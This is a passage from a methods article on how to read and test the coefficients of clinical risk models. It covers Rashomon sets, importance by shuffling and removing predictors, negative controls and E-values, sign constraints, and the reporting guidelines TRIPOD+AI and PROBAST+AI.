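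Suppose the coefficient for regular medicines is 0.10 in one general practice, with a standard error of 0.02, and 0.04 in another, with a standard error of 0.03. The difference of 0.06 has a standard error of √(0.02² + 0.03²), or 0.036, so chance could explain it, even though only the first coefficient is significant. A larger difference would suggest that the coefficient depends on something that varies between the practices, such as prescribing habits, the correlations between predictors or, for a common outcome, the mix of patients.

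Guan and colleagues tested their model on 22,079 stays from 2024 and 2025 that they had also used to fit it, so the test was not the external validation they describe. The formula even includes coefficients for the discharge years 2024 and 2025. They also did not re-estimate the coefficients. Refitting the model by year would have been worthwhile, because the adjusted odds of readmission were 15 times as high in 2023 as in 2021, a sign that practice or recording had changed drastically.

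A coefficient that stays the same across many hospitals is good evidence of an association but not of a causal effect, because the hospitals may share the same confounding.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

A precise coefficient may still come from only one of many models that predict about equally well, a collection called a Rashomon set. To use this set as a test, a developer chooses how much extra loss to tolerate, finds the models within that limit, and records the smallest and largest values the coefficient takes among them.

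For logistic regression, there is a good approximation that needs no search. With standardised predictors, an average weight w and a tolerated loss of ε per patient, the coefficient can lie anywhere in

b ± √(2ε × VIF/w)

The table shows this for the two inflammation markers from earlier, whose true coefficients are both 0.3, with w = 0.09 and ε = 0.001. When the markers' correlation is 0.95, the tolerance ε is about 6% of what they together contribute to the fit.

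| Correlation | Standard error, 500 patients | Standard error, 50,000 patients | Range in the Rashomon set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.05 | −0.18 to 0.78 |

Adding patients shrinks the standard error but not the range. With 50,000 patients, the data would clearly show that coefficients of 0.78 and −0.15 are not the best pair, but a hospital would hardly notice the difference in its predictions. The set also includes a formula with coefficients of 0 and 0.59, which omits the first marker. The two FasterRisk scores for breast cancer are a real example.

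If a coefficient keeps the same sign throughout the set, a model must use that predictor in that direction to predict accurately with these predictors. If the sign changes, the developers' choice of model determined the sign, and they should not present it as the reason for a patient's risk. The result depends on the tolerance. At ε = 0.0001, the coefficients of the correlated markers would range from 0.15 to 0.45, so their signs would not change. Developers therefore need to justify the tolerance by its effect on decisions, such as how many patients would cross a treatment threshold. The set also covers only the kinds of model and the predictors that the developers considered.

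### Removing and shuffling predictors

Importance tests measure how much worse the predictions become without a predictor. One version removes the predictor and refits the model. Another, permutation importance, keeps the fitted model and shuffles the predictor's values among the patients. The two can give very different results when predictors are correlated.

For a linear regression with standardised predictors, removing a predictor with coefficient b and refitting raises the mean squared error by b²/VIF, while shuffling its values raises the error by 2b². The table shows the results for two markers with coefficients of 0.3.

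| Test | Rise in error, uncorrelated markers | Rise in error, correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one marker and refit | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Shuffle one marker | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Shuffle one marker among patients who match on the other | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| Remove both markers | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Shuffle both markers together | 0.36 | 0.70 |

When one of the correlated markers is removed, refitting raises the other's coefficient from 0.3 to 0.585, and the model fits almost as well as before. Each marker therefore seems unnecessary, although removing both worsens the fit 20 times as much as the two single removals combined. Significance tests can mislead in the same way. In the logistic version with 500 patients, the likelihood-ratio statistic would be about 0.4 for removing either marker, far below the usual threshold of 3.8, but about 16 for removing both, against a threshold of 6.0. A developer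 who tested the markers one at a time could discard both, even though the model needs the pair.

Ordinary shuffling does not hide the correlated markers, but it creates improbable patients, with one marker very high and the other very low. Molnar and colleagues warn that this tests a model where it had little or no data. A common remedy is to shuffle only among patients who are similar on the other predictors, as in the third row, but Molnar and colleagues stress that this measures something different. Ordinary shuffling shows which predictors the model relies on, whereas this conditional shuffling credits a predictor only if the model uses it and it adds information the others lack. Two markers that duplicate each other therefore both score low.

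They advise interpreting strongly correlated predictors together and shuffling them as a group. Each patient then receives another patient's whole set of values, which keeps the correlation within the group. In the readmission model, cost and length of stay would form an obvious group. The grouping has to make sense to the people who will read the result, and they won't be able to tell from it which member of the group matters. A correlation near zero isn't enough to justify putting two predictors in separate groups, since they can still have a nonlinear relationship.

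Molnar and colleagues also show why developers should shuffle predictors in new data rather than in the data used to fit the model. They gave a flexible model 20 predictors unrelated to the outcome. The model used many of them, and SHAP listed them as important, but shuffling them in new data did not make the predictions worse. Repeated shuffles show how uncertain a predictor's importance is for one fitted model. To make a claim about patients in general, the developer also has to refit the model.

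Like coefficients, importance varies across a Rashomon set. Under the same approximation as before, the permutation importance of one of the correlated markers ranges from about zero to six times its value in the best model. A predictor with high importance may still be a suppressor or a consequence of the disease.

### Tests for a causal reading

Refitting a model cannot show that an association is causal. A causal interpretation requires starting with a causal diagram and, as Westreich and Greenland suggest, fitting a separate model for each predictor of interest, with adjustments chosen for that predictor alone.

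If the coefficient from the separate model differs from the one in the risk model by more than chance and non-collapsibility can explain, the risk model's coefficient is not the total effect. If they agree, both may still be biased by a confounder that the diagram omits. Fitting a model for every predictor raises the chance of a false positive, so it is better to specify the few effects of interest beforehand.

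Negative controls can reveal an omitted confounder. Suppose a study finds that older patients who take sleeping pills have 1.8 times the risk of admission for a hip fracture, after adjustment. The pills could cause falls, or frail people could be more likely to take them. The researchers repeat the analysis with an outcome that the pills have no known way of causing, such as appendicitis. If users have 1.4 times the risk of appendicitis, they must differ from non-users in some other respect, perhaps in how readily they go to hospital. Dividing 1.8 by 1.4 gives a corrected estimate of about 1.3, but the correction is fair only if the bias is equally strong for both outcomes.

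An odds ratio close to 1 for appendicitis would be encouraging, provided the study had enough cases to detect a difference. It would be only weak evidence against confounding by frailty, which affects hip fractures much more than appendicitis. The control can help detect only confounders it shares with the outcome of interest.

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to produce the result. If frailty multiplies the risk of fracture by k, and a share p₁ of users and p₀ of non-users are frail, then confounding multiplies the observed risk ratio by

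(1 + (k − 1) × p₁)/(1 + (k − 1) × p₀)

With k = 3, p₁ = 60% and p₀ = 20%, the factor is 2.2/1.4, or 1.57, and the risk ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.15. A common summary, the E-value, gives the weakest confounding that could account for everything. For a risk ratio R above 1 it is

R + √(R × (R − 1))

which is 3.0 for R = 1.8. A confounder could explain the whole association only if it tripled the risk of fracture and was three times as common among users, or was stronger on one side to make up for weakness on the other. These formulas are for risk ratios, so they suit odds ratios only when the outcome is rare.

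A large E-value is easy to overrate because it shows how much confounding the result could withstand, but not how much is present. Several modest confounders can also add up to a strong one. Frailty could plausibly be three times as common among people who take sleeping pills, so an E-value of 3.0 is not very reassuring here.

The best check on a coefficient is a randomised trial that changes the same predictor in similar patients, with the same outcome and follow-up. In the earlier example of Jane, the coefficient for blood-pressure drugs clearly fails this check, because the ordinary risk model gave her a higher risk on the drugs and the trials imply a lower one. If the trial and model results are odds ratios, both must be conditional on the same predictors or both marginal. Agreement supports only the coefficient for that treatment. Many predictors in a risk model, such as age or a past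 diagnosis, will never have a trial.

### Clinicians' review and sign constraints

Doctors can often see that a coefficient's sign is wrong without any of these tests, as they did with asthma in the pneumonia model. Their review takes little effort and can expose errors that resampling repeats, such as a variable coded in reverse or a pattern of treatment. A surprising sign should prompt questions about units, correlated predictors and who received which care.

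An expert can usually find a reason for whatever sign appears, which is the weakness of this method. Guan and colleagues attribute the negative cost coefficient to more thorough treatment and better preparation for discharge. They also note that severely ill patients need more resources and are more likely to return, which would have explained a positive coefficient equally well. They add that cost itself probably does not protect anyone. The review would be more convincing if clinicians wrote down the sign they expected, and why, before they saw the estimate. They would also have to consider the other predictors, since the expected sign for cost alone may differ from the expected sign for cost at equal length of stay.

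Developers can go further and forbid coefficient signs that clinicians consider implausible. This can be reasonable when there is a strong physical or medical case for expecting a particular sign and the model will guide treatment, as with radiation doses. But a constraint can hide an error without correcting it, as it did in the Groningen simulations. In the unlucky sample where the two inflammation markers had coefficients of 0.8 and −0.2, forbidding negative values would give roughly 0.61 and 0, although the true values are both 0.3.

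A constraint can also remove a correct coefficient. In the earlier blood-pressure example, a clinician who knows that the disease is equally common at every age might forbid the age coefficient of −0.02. The refitted model would have a single coefficient, about 0.036 for pressure. It would give a man of 40 and a man of 80 the same risk at a pressure of 130, though their true log-odds differ by 0.8.

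Finally, constraints bias the results towards what people already believed. If a predictor has no relation to the outcome and its estimate has a standard error of 0.15, a ban on negative values sets half of the estimates to zero and leaves the positive half unchanged, so the average estimate becomes 0.06 instead of zero. Across many studies, such a predictor would sometimes look harmful and never protective. A constrained coefficient that agrees with medical opinion is therefore no evidence for that opinion, and developers should publish the unconstrained estimate beside the constrained one.

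### What the guidelines ask about coefficients

Two sets of guidelines shape how researchers report and judge clinical prediction models. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for writing them up. In the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), Collins, Moons, Dhiman and colleagues ask developers for several things that a reader of coefficients needs:

- the initial list of predictors and any selection before modelling
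- the units and categories of every predictor, and any rescaling
- treatments that patients received, and how the analysis handled them
- any methods used to examine stability, such as the bootstrap
- how the coefficients varied between hospitals or countries, if the developers examined this
- the full model, which for a regression means the equation

Collins and colleagues also tell authors not to interpret their findings beyond what the study supports. But their checklist has no item for the coefficients' standard errors, the correlations between predictors or how authors intend the coefficients to be read. Their examples of stability cover the selection of predictors, performance and individual predictions, but not the signs and sizes of coefficients. Authors could follow the whole checklist and still describe a predictor with an unstable coefficient as a risk factor.

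*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of a model and of its evaluation. It has 34 questions, 16 about development and 18 about evaluation. None concerns collinearity or the sign or size of a coefficient, but some are indirectly relevant, such as whether the sample was large enough, whether the developers handled continuous predictors properly and dealt with overfitting, and whether any resampling repeated all the development steps. Yuan and colleagues' analysis would fall short on the last of these because it kept the predictors fixed.

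The tool's earlier version, which *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning* applies to cancer models, included questions more relevant to the coefficients. They covered whether developers had avoided selecting predictors by one-at-a-time tests and whether the published weights matched the analysis. The new list includes neither question. This fits the tool's purpose, because Moons and colleagues define bias as systematic error in the estimates of a model's predictive performance. A low risk of bias is therefore a judgement about how far to believe the reported accuracy. It does not support an associational or causal reading of a coefficient, so a reader who wants one has to look for the test specific to that reading.

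| Test | Reading it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a patient's risk by hand | Model | Whether patients follow the formula |
| Range across a Rashomon set | Model, when accurate prediction requires the sign | Other predictors and kinds of model |
| Shuffling a predictor or a group | Model | Whether the predictor itself is associated with the outcome |
| VIF | None alone; helps explain a large standard error | Small samples, omitted variables, suppression |
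| Bootstrap of the whole development | Associational | Errors in the original data |
| Refitting in other hospitals or years | Associational | Confounding that all of them share |
| Removing a predictor and refitting | Associational, for what it adds to the others | Information it shares with them |
| Causal diagram and separate model | Causal, if the diagram is right | Confounders missing from the diagram |
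| Negative control | Causal, as supporting evidence | Confounders that do not affect the control |
| Sensitivity analysis | Causal, as supporting evidence | Whether such a confounder exists |
| Comparison with a trial | Causal, for that treatment | Different patients and all other coefficients |
| Clinicians' review of signs | None alone; shows where to look | Wrong sizes, and wrong signs that people expect |
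| Sign constraints | None | Correct coefficients with an unexpected sign |
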